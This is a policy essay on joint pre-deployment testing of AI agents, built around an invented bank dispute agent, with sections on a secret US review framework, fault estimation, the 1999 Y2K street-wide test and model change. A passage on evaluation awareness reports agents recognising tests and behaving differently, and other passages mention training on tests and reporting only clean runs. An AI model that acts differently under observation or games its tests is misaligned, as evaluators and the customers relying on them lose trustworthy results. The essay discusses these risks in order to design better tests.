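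The order's 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, though people often describe it as ending at public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners have the model before the public does. A joint exercise would have to fit between the two releases, since the deployers and infrastructure providers wouldn't have the model any earlier.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results or even say that a review took place, so outsiders can't judge the findings.

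The review covers what the model can do in a cyberattack, and the partners' access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Both are useful, but a bank could use early access to find and fix every weakness in its payment software and still not know that its dispute agent will file claims twice when the card network is slow. The model could also pass the government's review without anyone connecting it to a bank's tools, clerks or suppliers.

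Early access would still be a good starting point for a joint exercise. The companies have already agreed on confidentiality, and the developer has engineers ready to answer questions. The bank could prepare the scenario with the previous model and repeat it when the new one arrives. That would take a few days of the partners' time, while planning a four-company exercise from scratch could easily take longer than the access period.

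### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework by 1 August 2026 and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

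Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the text on 1 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. One is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a model before release. The government says it derived these partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that at least some are organisations that would later deploy the model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was ready. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

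There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Published tests could help attackers, and a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do well on them. Customer lists are also commercially sensitive. A columnist at Semafor argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private. The columnist accepts that keeping the whole process secret doesn't inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines that way, but adds that few people expect anyone to be able to truly certify an AI model as safe.

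The critics include more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right, which jointly asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Some critics worry about executive power. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may have them, without oversight from Congress. Others worry about competition. The large companies have read the rules, but open-source developers were largely left out, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

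Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that a published evaluation would help a deployer tell whether the model or the installation is at fault when an agent fails. This argument matters more to the bank, which could use the evaluation to rule out faults that the evaluators had tested for. But duplicate claims caused by three companies' rules together are the fault of neither the model nor the installation.

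De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a sensible compromise in which the government could publish what makes an AI model subject to review, how long the review lasts and how a developer can challenge a decision, while keeping its testing methods classified. US export controls have long worked this way. Officials publish measurable limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know when the rules apply, but the methods they use to assess a product remain classified. The executive order requires a classified testing process but doesn't say that the framework around it must be secret, and it is hard to believe that all seven pages of the framework would help an attacker.

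A joint exercise could follow the same rule. The script can stay secret, but participants should know in advance who will see the results and who can delay a launch because of them.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

Even the voluntary framework may not feel voluntary to the companies. De Mooy suggests that they probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them, and notes that the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. The Next Web says the order's earlier draft contained a mandatory 90-day review before release, whereas Gizmodo described the 90 days as part of a voluntary framework.

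A voluntary scheme is easier to start and gives companies less reason to hide things, but the companies with the most to hide can stay out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the definition of a covered model is too narrow. Developers that take part may also face more probing questions about their models and training data than those that don't. Congress could instead require testing before release, as some proposed bills would.

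Developments since October have mostly concerned voluntary promises by developers. In September, six technology companies signed a one-page agreement with the White House on internal controls and audits. On 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps may improve how a developer monitors its own models, but the announced milestones don't require it to rehearse anything with its customers or suppliers.

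Banerjee and Aarne propose starting their exercises with one or two volunteer companies and adding two or three more in the second year. By the third, participation could become mandatory for developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Starting with volunteers and requiring participation later makes sense for joint exercises too, because nobody yet knows how to run one well with a live frontier system. A law passed now would probably mandate the wrong details.

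Tying participation to federal contracts gives the government influence over the developer, but not necessarily over the card network or a bank's cloud provider. The bank has an agreement with each of them, so it would be easier to arrange the obligation through the bank. Its supervisor could require an exercise before the bank lets an agent move large sums of money, much as EU law already requires threat-led tests of financial firms. The bank could then write participation into its contracts with suppliers. A large bank could probably insist on this, but a small one might have to accept the cloud provider's standard terms unless the supervisor also placed a duty on the provider or let small banks share one exercise.

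Making the exercises mandatory could also make them easier, because if a bad result can stop a launch, all four companies have a reason to choose a scenario they expect to pass. A requirement would work better if an outsider chose some of the scenarios and if the penalties were for refusing access, hiding findings or leaving dangerous faults unrepaired. A bank that discovers duplicate claims and fixes them before launch should be allowed to go ahead. Otherwise it will choose an easier scenario next time, such as one in which the card network is never slow.

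## How could one show that a joint exercise found something new?

Suppose the four companies spend £200,000 on an honest exercise and find 25 faults. The exercise may have been less valuable than they think, because their own test records might already include 20 of those faults. They might also have found the other five if each company had spent its £50,000 share on more of its own tests.

The exercise should therefore be credited only with faults that competent single-party testing would have missed given the same extra money and time. That testing would probably find some faults that the exercise missed, and a fair comparison has to count these too. None of the AI exercises described so far made this comparison.

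A list of findings is weak evidence that a joint exercise found something new, because almost any extra day of testing turns something up. Some findings may also come from the exercise itself, such as a practice account that somebody set up wrongly. Asking people afterwards whether they could have found a fault alone doesn't help much, since most faults look obvious once someone has explained them. The earlier verdicts on the 2026 incidents have the same weakness.

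### A study that could answer the question

An outside organiser, perhaps a university, could build a proper study around the bank's dispute agent. Before joint work starts, each company would give the organiser a dated copy of its test results, a list of the faults it knows about, and a prediction of what will happen in each scenario. For example, the bank might say it is 95% sure that the suspend button stops every claim within a minute.

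The organiser keeps the test records and predictions sealed until the end. The records then show which faults somebody already knew about, and the predictions show which results were surprising. If the card network had privately predicted a 40% chance of duplicate claims on a slow evening, a telephone call might have been enough to expose them without the exercise.

The organiser then makes two identical copies of the system under test. The companies use one for the joint exercise and test their own parts of the other separately, with another £200,000 and the same number of weeks. This money has to pay for good testers with new ideas, because any joint exercise would compare well with rerunning old scripts. Each company also needs different staff for each copy, since someone who saw duplicates arrive in the joint exercise would know to look for them in the separate tests. Both copies need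 equally realistic data, so that the effect of better data isn't mistaken for a benefit of testing jointly.

A stricter study would add a third copy, for which the companies exchange documents and answer one another's written questions but run nothing together. This would show how much of the benefit comes from sharing information alone.

Someone outside the teams should also plant known defects, called seeded faults, to measure how much the testing detects. A seeded fault could be a shortened timeout, a name missing from a contact list or an old bug that the developer has already fixed. Some faults should lie within one company, and others should depend on two or more. If the joint exercise finds most of the shared faults and the separate tests find most of the internal ones, the bank has a good reason to pay for both kinds of testing.

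People tend to seed faults that are easy to imagine, so it is better to copy them from real incidents. Seeded faults can also hide other faults. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, compare a bug to a closed door, because it blocks access to other bugs until someone fixes it. If a seeded fault stops the agent from filing claims, nobody will see whether it files the same claim twice. The organiser should plant only a few faults at a time and must remove them all before launch.

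Finally, judges from outside the four companies classify every finding without knowing which kind of testing produced it. An editor has to rewrite the reports first, because a mention of four companies on one call would reveal that a finding came from the joint exercise. The judges decide whether each fault is genuine, how much harm it could do and whether two reports describe the same fault. If the extra separate tests also found two of the exercise's five new faults, the exercise gets credit for three.

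One such study would cover only one agent. A convincing answer would need perhaps a dozen deployments, each costing at least twice as much as the exercise alone. Most companies could afford a cheaper version that keeps the sealed records and predictions but drops the second copy. It would show what nobody had known beforehand, though not what the extra tests would have found.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

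The overlap between two sets of tests can also give a rough idea of how many faults both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, with two inspectors in place of the two catches. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method requires three counts: the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found.

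In the example, single-party tests found 40 faults and the joint exercise found 25, with 20 in common. The companies therefore know of 45 different faults. The exercise caught 20 of the 40 faults that the single-party tests had found, or half. If it also caught half of all the faults that exist, its 25 findings are half of the total:

*Estimated total = 40 × 25 ÷ 20 = 50*

This leaves about five faults that nobody has seen.

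The calculation assumes that the two sets of tests are independent, so that a fault the companies found alone is no more likely than any other to appear in the exercise. Boundary failures break this assumption because each company's part passes its own tests. Suppose the companies had found all 40 ordinary faults alone but had no chance of finding a boundary failure. The exercise's five new faults would then all be boundary failures, and we could not use its success rate with ordinary faults to estimate how many more boundary failures there are.

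| Share of boundary failures that the exercise catches | Boundary failures that exist | Still unseen | True total of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 20% | 25 | 20 | 65 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 90 |

The estimate of 50 is right only if the exercise catches half of the boundary failures. It is probably too low, because an evening covers only a few scenarios and a boundary failure may occur only under an unusual combination of settings. The estimate would be too high if an exercise was aimed well enough at boundary failures to catch more than half of them. That could happen, but it would be rash to count on it.

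Even slight dependence between samples can distort the estimate. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example with three samples. Members that appeared in the first sample had a 60% chance of appearing in the second, while the rest had a 50% chance. Together the samples caught 87.5% of the population, but the method estimated that they had caught about 95%. For a population of 1,000, the estimate would be about 42 unseen members instead of the actual 125.

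Two sets of tests are also very few, since *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Four companies in one exercise don't count as four inspectors, because they all watch the same events. The AI safety institutes' joint tests have a similar limitation, because some participants only examined runs that someone else had produced.

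Seeded boundary failures can partly fill the gap. If the organiser plants ten and the exercise catches two, it seems to catch about 20%, so the five real failures it found suggest a total of 25. But with only ten seeds, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, which would put the total between nine and about 200. The organiser can therefore warn the bank that many failures may remain, but can't reliably say how many.

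### How little a clean result proves

The number of remaining faults also doesn't measure the risk to customers. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The bank mainly needs to know how often a dispute will go wrong.

Suppose the developer runs the agent 30 times, independently and under the same conditions, and sees no failure. If the agent really failed in 10% of runs, it would still have about a 4% chance of getting through all 30. The usual way to express this is to find the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening:

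*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 ÷ n*

This is the upper 95% bound. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies the bound to a bank that handles 10,000 disputes a day.

| Clean runs | Failure rate they still allow | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 |

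If an exercise releases 600 disputes on one slow evening, it counts as one run, not 600, for a failure that depends on what kind of evening it is. All 600 disputes share the same network, queue and two clerks. The approximation doesn't work for one run, but the exact formula gives a bound of 95%, so one clean evening is compatible with a fault that would appear on 19 slow evenings out of 20.

A developer can also make a clean result meaningless by repeating the runs until it gets one. If the agent fails 10% of the time, a batch of 30 runs has a 4% chance of having no failures. If the developer runs 20 batches and reports only the best, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 58%.

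*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a method that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The limit holds at its stated confidence level even if the developer checks it after every run and stops as soon as it is low enough.

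The idea builds on an older estimate, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of observations. For example, if 500 practice disputes include six kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance that the next dispute brings a new kind is about 6 ÷ 500, or 1.2%. Many one-off failures suggest that other kinds have yet to appear. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also use this estimate and call it an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true figure in just 53% of cases, so it would be a weak basis for a decision to launch.

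Neither method fits a joint exercise very well. In its basic form, the method of Li and colleagues assumes that test cases are drawn independently from the same mix of cases the agent will meet in service. They extend it to a different mix, provided the developer knows how the two mixes differ. A joint exercise deliberately picks unusual problems, and the bank doesn't know how often the card network will take 90 seconds to confirm a claim. The methods are more useful for the developer's overnight runs. A joint exercise that finds no problems can only support a narrow statement, such as that no duplicates appeared on one evening with one restart and 90-second confirmations.

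### The street-wide test of 1999

The closest historical comparison is Wall Street's preparation for the year 2000. Many computers stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Securities firms trade with one another through shared exchanges and clearing organisations, so a firm that had repaired its own computers could still fail to complete a trade. Shortly before Wall Street's test, an article on the website LLRX argued that good results from a company's own systems were not enough, because systems had to work together across the industry.

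The Securities Industry Association (SIA), a trade body, held a trial for the millennium bug in July 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street Firms Invest in Testing Computers for 'Millennium Bug'* reports that 12 exchanges and 29 firms took part after months of testing their own systems. Tech Monitor, which counts 28 firms, reports that 10% of the test transactions failed, but that the SIA blamed the date change for less than 1%.

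The full test followed over six weekends in March and April 1999. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's report to Congress that July (SEC, 1999), more than 350 clearing broker-dealers (firms that settle trades for themselves and others) took part, along with exchanges, clearing organisations and mutual funds. They set their computers to dates around the new year and followed scripts that took trades from order to settlement, often with a partner firm. American Banker's *Securities Industry in Massive Year-2000 Simulation* describes 850 test conditions and about 5,000 people.

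The test produced about 260,000 results, of which 6,868 (roughly 2.6%) were unsuccessful. Only four faults involved the date. The SEC says that these accounted for 0.02% of the results, or about 50. ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999) reports that some documents showed the year 1900, while other routines left the year blank.

Four date faults is a very low number for such a large test. An SEC (1999) press release says that the test cost more than $100 million, while ESJ gives the SIA's own estimate as $10 million, which may leave out what firms spent on their own staff. Each fault therefore cost more than $25 million to find by the SEC's figure, or $2.5 million by the SIA's.

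The low count could mean that the firms' own repairs had worked, or that the test was bad at finding the remaining faults. Seeded faults could have helped to separate these explanations, but the published accounts don't mention any. It is also unclear whether single-party testing would have missed the four faults. On 15 March, after the street-wide test had begun, only 29% of a selection of large firms told the SEC that their internal tests were complete, so the remaining tests might have found some of the faults anyway. A smaller joint test did rather well by comparison. In February, 29 firms spent one day testing the New York Stock Exchange's bond trading system and found two date problems.

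The other 6,800 or so unsuccessful results may be more interesting for joint exercises. The SEC attributes most of them to causes unrelated to the date, such as data entry mistakes. ESJ adds that firms misunderstood one another about the test procedures, and that a piece of communications equipment broke down and affected several firms' data circuits, though equipment can also break down on an ordinary trading day. The organisers were looking for date errors, so they had good reason to set these results aside, but an organiser looking for boundary failures would have wanted to go through them.

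The SIA also classified the results of its own test. Tisdale reported for CBS News that after the 1998 trial, the SIA attributed some problems to the way the test had been set up. These included computers that didn't recognise valid test symbols and trades that went to the wrong exchange. The explanation may well be correct, but outside judges would have made it more convincing.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found hundreds of computer problems at the new year but no serious disruption. Its list of US examples includes no securities firm, but the committee expected that the full extent of the problems would never be known, because companies had no incentive to report them.

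The quiet new year could have followed a very useful street-wide test or one that changed almost nothing. GAO's *Insurance Industry*, from the US Congress's audit office, says that bank regulators relied mainly on examining individual institutions, while broad joint testing suited the securities industry better. The Senate committee's list includes US banking problems, such as duplicate charges to credit cards after merchants failed to install a free software update. These problems are weak evidence for joint testing, because there were far more merchants than brokers and few of them would have been invited to a joint test. Japan and Hong Kong had also completed some industry testing, yet the committee lists glitches at 12 small Japanese brokerages and wrong calculations in the Hong Kong Futures Exchange's options pricing system.

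### Reasons to distrust a good result

Unlike the stockbrokers' computers, an AI agent may recognise that it is being tested and perhaps behave differently as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. A few agents in the institutes' July 2025 exercise seemed to notice the simulation. In the incidents of 2026, Claude mistook real systems for part of a test, and in a replay it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. A model's behaviour can therefore depend on whether it believes it is being tested, so a test can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in service.

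Realistic conditions help. Seah and colleagues used simulated tools and took most of their tasks from public collections that a model could have seen in training. A joint exercise can instead use new disputes and the card network's own staging system. The organiser can also repeat each scenario with weaker and stronger signs that it is a test. If the agent files duplicates in 2% of runs when the signs are weak and never when they are obvious, the clean runs shouldn't reassure anyone. The agent's written reasoning may show that it recognised the test in some runs, but an agent that doesn't mention the test may still have noticed it. Many boundary failures don't depend on the agent's beliefs. In the invented exercise, the queue would have sent every claim twice whatever the agent believed.

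People can recognise a test too, and they get better at passing it. The share of unsuccessful results on Wall Street fell from 10% in 1998 to 2.6% in 1999. Better systems may explain some of the drop, but American Banker notes that the firms had already tried out the scripts in the 1998 trial. The industry still rehearses together, and SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test Archives* reports that about 98% of test transactions succeeded in the 2024 round, generally comparable with earlier years. That figure alone can't show whether the same few connections fail every October. Rehearsal is still worthwhile because it removes silly mistakes before the expensive part begins, but the organiser should keep some scenarios back, try them on staff who have not practised, and report those results separately.

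The companies may also choose scenarios that they expect to pass. Sealed predictions make this easy to spot, because they show when all four companies are, say, 99% sure of passing. The companies would learn little from such a scenario unless they are wrong. It would be better for each company to nominate the scenarios that worry it most and for the outside organiser to pick from the combined list, preferring those on which the companies' predictions differ. The organiser also needs to control the scoring. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing tasks to an evaluation and setting its rules, such as what counts as harm. An outsider who supplies a difficult scenario has little influence if the developer then decides that issuing three duplicate refunds counts as a pass.

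Finally, a good result can make people careless. The bank might cut the night desk from two clerks to one because the exercise went well, and end up worse off than if it had never held one. In 1999 the SEC warned that no testing process would uncover every problem in such an interconnected industry, and it kept working on contingency plans after the good results came in. The bank can likewise keep its safeguards until the agent has a record in real service. It can also ask its managers before and after the exercise how likely they think a serious failure is. If their estimate falls from 30% to 5% after an exercise that caught only two of ten seeded faults, the organiser should show them the eight that went undetected.

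## What is a result worth when the system keeps changing?

An exercise tests the dispute agent as it was on one evening. By the following week, the developer may have rewritten a safety filter, the cloud provider may have shortened a timeout and the night clerk may have left. Many such changes make no difference, but the four companies need some way to recognise a material change, meaning one large enough to put the earlier result in doubt.

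### What can change, and who finds out

At least nine things can change during or after an exercise, and the bank controls only a few of them.

| What changes | Who controls it | How the bank would probably find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Developer | From a notice, if the model's name changes |
| The system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each dispute) | Developer and bank, each for its own part | From its own records, or from the developer |
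| Safety filters | Developer, sometimes the cloud provider | When ordinary claims stop going through |
| Request routing, which decides which servers or version handle a dispute | Developer or cloud provider | Only if the answers get worse |
| Tools and permissions | Bank and card network | From its own approvals and the network's announcements |
| Serving software | Whoever hosts the model | Rarely |
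| Hardware | Cloud provider | Rarely |
| The bank's settings, such as the refund limit | Bank | It made the change, but the other companies may not know |
| Customers' habits | Nobody | From a change in the disputes themselves |

A deployer can change a system substantially without changing its code. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The personnel department uses the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the software and training data stay the same. The bank does something similar when it raises the agent's refund limit from £200 to £500.

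Customers' habits are the hardest to track because nobody decides to change them. If a popular video explains which phrases get a quick refund, the agent will face a different mix of disputes the next day.

Improving one part can also harm another. In another of CERRE's invented examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to estimate the risk of surgery. Two systems from other vendors use that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to set the alarms on the ward. The first vendor updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two now receive estimates that mean something slightly different, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them.

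The same could happen at the bank. Suppose the agent passes a dispute to a clerk whenever its confidence is below 80%. A new model's confidence scores might be lower, perhaps correctly, so the agent would pass on one case in ten instead of one in twenty. The bank's clerks can review 500 cases a day, and they would suddenly receive 1,000.

### How quickly models come and go

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. These models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts even tiny improvements, some within the margin of error, so a stricter count would make several of these periods moderately longer.

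When a new model takes the lead, the bank can keep running its agent on the old one for a while. But the developer and the bank now have a reason to switch, and eventually the old model is retired. The release dates below come from Epoch AI's data, and the other dates from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Release | Notice of retirement | Retirement | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
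| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 14 months |

A bank that followed the ECB's timetable for threat-led tests could spend six months preparing and 12 weeks testing. If it had started on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, it would have finished testing at the end of April 2026. Anthropic announced the model's retirement five weeks later, and requests to the model began to fail two months after that. Publishing the lessons also takes time; CISA released its playbook seven months after its first AI exercise. A one-evening exercise needs less preparation, so a bank that planned it early could still use the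 result for most of a year.

Developers give notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for models in general release and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews, and it can move faster for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, which is probably more useful for planning an exercise. It retired Opus 4.1 on its earliest date, 5 August 2026, but kept Sonnet 4.5 for two months past its own.

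Six months' notice doesn't guarantee six months to test the replacement. A table quoted in *Clarification needed*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5. By November, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had released on 29 September, ten weeks before GPT-5's shutdown. A bank that spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 could still switch to it, but OpenAI no longer recommended it.

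A host may retire a model on a different date from the developer. Snowflake, whose customers run AI models on data they store with it, scheduled Claude Opus 4 for removal on 1 May 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's own date (*Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*). It planned to keep Claude Sonnet 3.7 for nearly ten weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn it (*Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*). Snowflake dropped Google's Gemini 3 Pro just over four months after the model's release. A bank that uses a host has to check the host's dates itself. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own service, but advises those on cloud platforms not to rely on an email.

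### A rough model of how a result ages

Suppose the companies make *r* changes a week, and each change independently has a probability *p* of invalidating the result. After *t* weeks they have made *rt* changes, and the result still holds only if none of them invalidated it:

*Chance that the result still holds = (1 − p)ʳᵗ, which is about exp(−rpt) when p is small*

With two changes a week and a 2% chance for each, the figure after 13 weeks is exp(−0.52), or about 0.59. The table shows how much the figure depends on *p*. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured *p* for a joint exercise.

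| Chance that one change invalidates the result | After 4 weeks | After 13 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 88% | 77% | 59% |
| 2% | 85% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 67% | 27% | 7% | under 1% |

The bank could estimate *p* by repeating the tests after every change. If one of the first 50 changes, made over about six months, altered the result, the estimate would be 2%. But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%, so the chance of the result lasting 13 weeks could be anywhere from 5% to 99%. The formula shows that small changes add up, but the bank can't use it to set an expiry date.

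The calculation also assumes that every change is equally likely to invalidate the result. Suppose the developer replaces the model in week six, and the replacement has a 60% chance of invalidating the result. The chance that the result still holds after 13 weeks then falls from 59% to 24%. The replacement lowers the chance as much as 45 ordinary changes would, or about 23 weeks' worth.

Changes are often related, too. If the cloud provider copies one new timeout to 26 groups of servers, its log may show 26 changes, but it has made only one. The chance that the result holds is then 98%, not 59%. Other changes are dangerous only in combination. The card network can safely take longer to confirm claims if the queue waits even longer before resending them, and the provider can safely shorten that wait if confirmations are quick. If both companies make their change, the bank gets duplicates,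 a risk that can't be described by giving each change its own probability.

Banks that share a model can also lose their results at the same time. If ten banks each had an independent 41% chance of losing their results within 13 weeks, the chance of all ten losing them would be about 1 in 8,000. If every loss came from the developer changing the shared model, the chance of all ten losing them would be 41%. After such a change, all ten would want help retesting from the same engineers in the same week.

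### Freeze the system, or follow its changes?

The simplest response is to forbid changes. This is easy for the evening of the exercise, when the four companies can agree not to release anything. If one has to make an emergency repair, the observers can record the time and treat the rest of the evening as a test of a different system.

Freezing the system afterwards is harder. The bank can ask for a dated version of the model instead of using a general name that might later refer to a newer one. But this doesn't freeze the servers and software around the model, and changes to those gave users worse answers in Anthropic's serving faults of 2025. The freeze also ends when the developer retires the model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that, and a bank can keep a model with public parameters on its own computers for as long as it likes.

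A frozen system also misses repairs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software weaknesses in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Mythos. Attackers can read these disclosures, so a bank that put off security repairs for three months to preserve an exercise result would be taking on more risk than the result is worth.

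The bank can instead let the system change and ask every company to log what it changed, when, and how to undo it. If the agent starts misbehaving on Thursday, the companies can look at what they changed on Wednesday, though the log doesn't keep the exercise's result valid. Freezing the system makes sense for the exercise and perhaps the first weeks of service, while logging is more realistic after that.

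The companies also need to warn one another about some changes in advance. At two changes a week, the bank would receive about 100 notices a year, and its staff would soon stop reading them. It would be better to send a notice only when a change affects something another company relies on.

Even then, the sender may not know who relies on it. Suppose the card network plans maintenance that will slow its confirmations to 90 seconds. The bank may see no problem, because only the cloud provider knows that its queue resends claims after 60 seconds. The notice has to reach all three of the other companies, and somebody at each should have to say whether the change affects them. An urgent repair can't wait for their replies, so the company should make it and send the notice the same day.

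OpenAI publishes a dated log of changes to its service, but customers who rely on public announcements like this have to work out for themselves which changes matter. In *Clarification needed*, a customer asks whether the name "gpt-5-mini" will keep working after OpenAI shuts down the dated version, and whether switching to it would be safe. OpenAI's retirement list gives both names the same shutdown date, so switching would not have avoided the shutdown. A customer with a named engineer to call could have got an answer quickly.

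### Tests that can run again

A regression test repeats an old check after a change, to see whether a repaired fault has come back. The duplicate claims in the invented exercise would suit this kind of test. Software could slow the card network's test system to 90 seconds, release 20 practice disputes and count the claims that arrive. The queue follows fixed rules, so the companies need only one run after each relevant change.

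The agent's own behaviour is harder to check, because its results vary by chance. Huo and colleagues recommend tools that replay a recorded run closely enough to reproduce a failure, but current testing software offers little support for this.

Suppose the old model reveals a confidential fraud check to customers in 2% of disputes, and the new one in 4%. The bank needs about 1,140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it makes this comparison after each of the 26 changes in 13 weeks, it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing gets worse.

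Tests also go out of date. An automated test may use a stand-in for the card network, and if the network changes how it recognises duplicates, the test will keep passing until someone updates the stand-in. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another product. Anthropic's newer models reject any request that changes the temperature setting from its default, so a bank that had lowered the temperature to make its runs more consistent can't repeat the same test on them.

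A developer may also train a model on the tests, deliberately or not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers promise not to train on test material without the testers' consent. It also suggests adding recognisable data to the material, so that testers can later check whether a model has learnt from it. The bank could also keep some of its practice disputes private.

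Some findings can't become automated tests because they depend on people. Repeating the whole exercise after every change would be absurd, so the companies should retest only the boundaries that the change affects:

| Change | What to test again | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Overnight runs of the agent, then an evening with the clerks | Developer and bank |
| New timeout or resending rule | The slow card network | Cloud provider, developer and card network |
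| Higher refund limit | Approvals and the number of cases that clerks must review | Bank |
| New dispute manager | A night call asking the provider to pause the queue | Bank and cloud provider |
| New rule for recognising duplicates | Two claims for one purchase | Card network and developer |

Retesting only the boundaries that a change affects takes much less work, but it depends on knowing which ones those are. The control structure diagram from an STPA helps if its arrows are correct. In CERRE's hospital, a planner who thought that the risk scores mattered only to surgeons would not retest the ward alarms. The companies could guard against such mistakes by repeating one randomly chosen scenario every three months, whatever has changed.

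An exercise can also test whether the companies notice a change. At 19:15, the developer could switch the practice agent to a different version without telling the bank's staff. The control team would know, and an engineer would be ready to switch it back. Observers would record how long it takes someone to notice and whether anyone can find out which version is running. For the test to be fair, the two versions need to differ visibly, for example in how many cases they pass to the clerks.

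Noticing a bad update is of limited use unless the bank can undo it. A rollback drill tests whether the bank can return to the old version, and it should start when the agent is halfway through its work. If the new version has recorded 300 open claims in a format that the old version can't read, the old version may find no claims and file all 300 again. Observers should count duplicate claims as well as time the switch.

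The old version may also no longer exist, since requests to a retired Claude model fail. At least one drill should leave the bank with no model to return to. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export-control order shows that this can happen. The bank would then need enough clerks to handle 10,000 disputes a day, or a way to decide which customers can wait.

### How rules define a material change

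The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices settle much of this question in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that makers submit a plan describing the changes they intend to make, how they will develop, test and introduce each one, and an assessment of the effects. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce the listed changes without applying again, although some other changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

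A plan permits the maker to make only some changes. In an earlier draft covering medical devices in general, the FDA wanted "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", according to the law firm King & Spalding.

The four companies could write a similar plan for the dispute agent. For example, it could let the cloud provider change the queue's waiting time without asking anyone, as long as the queue still waits longer than the card network's slowest confirmation and the slow-network test passes. The provider would need to get that confirmation time from the network, so the companies would have to write the plan together.

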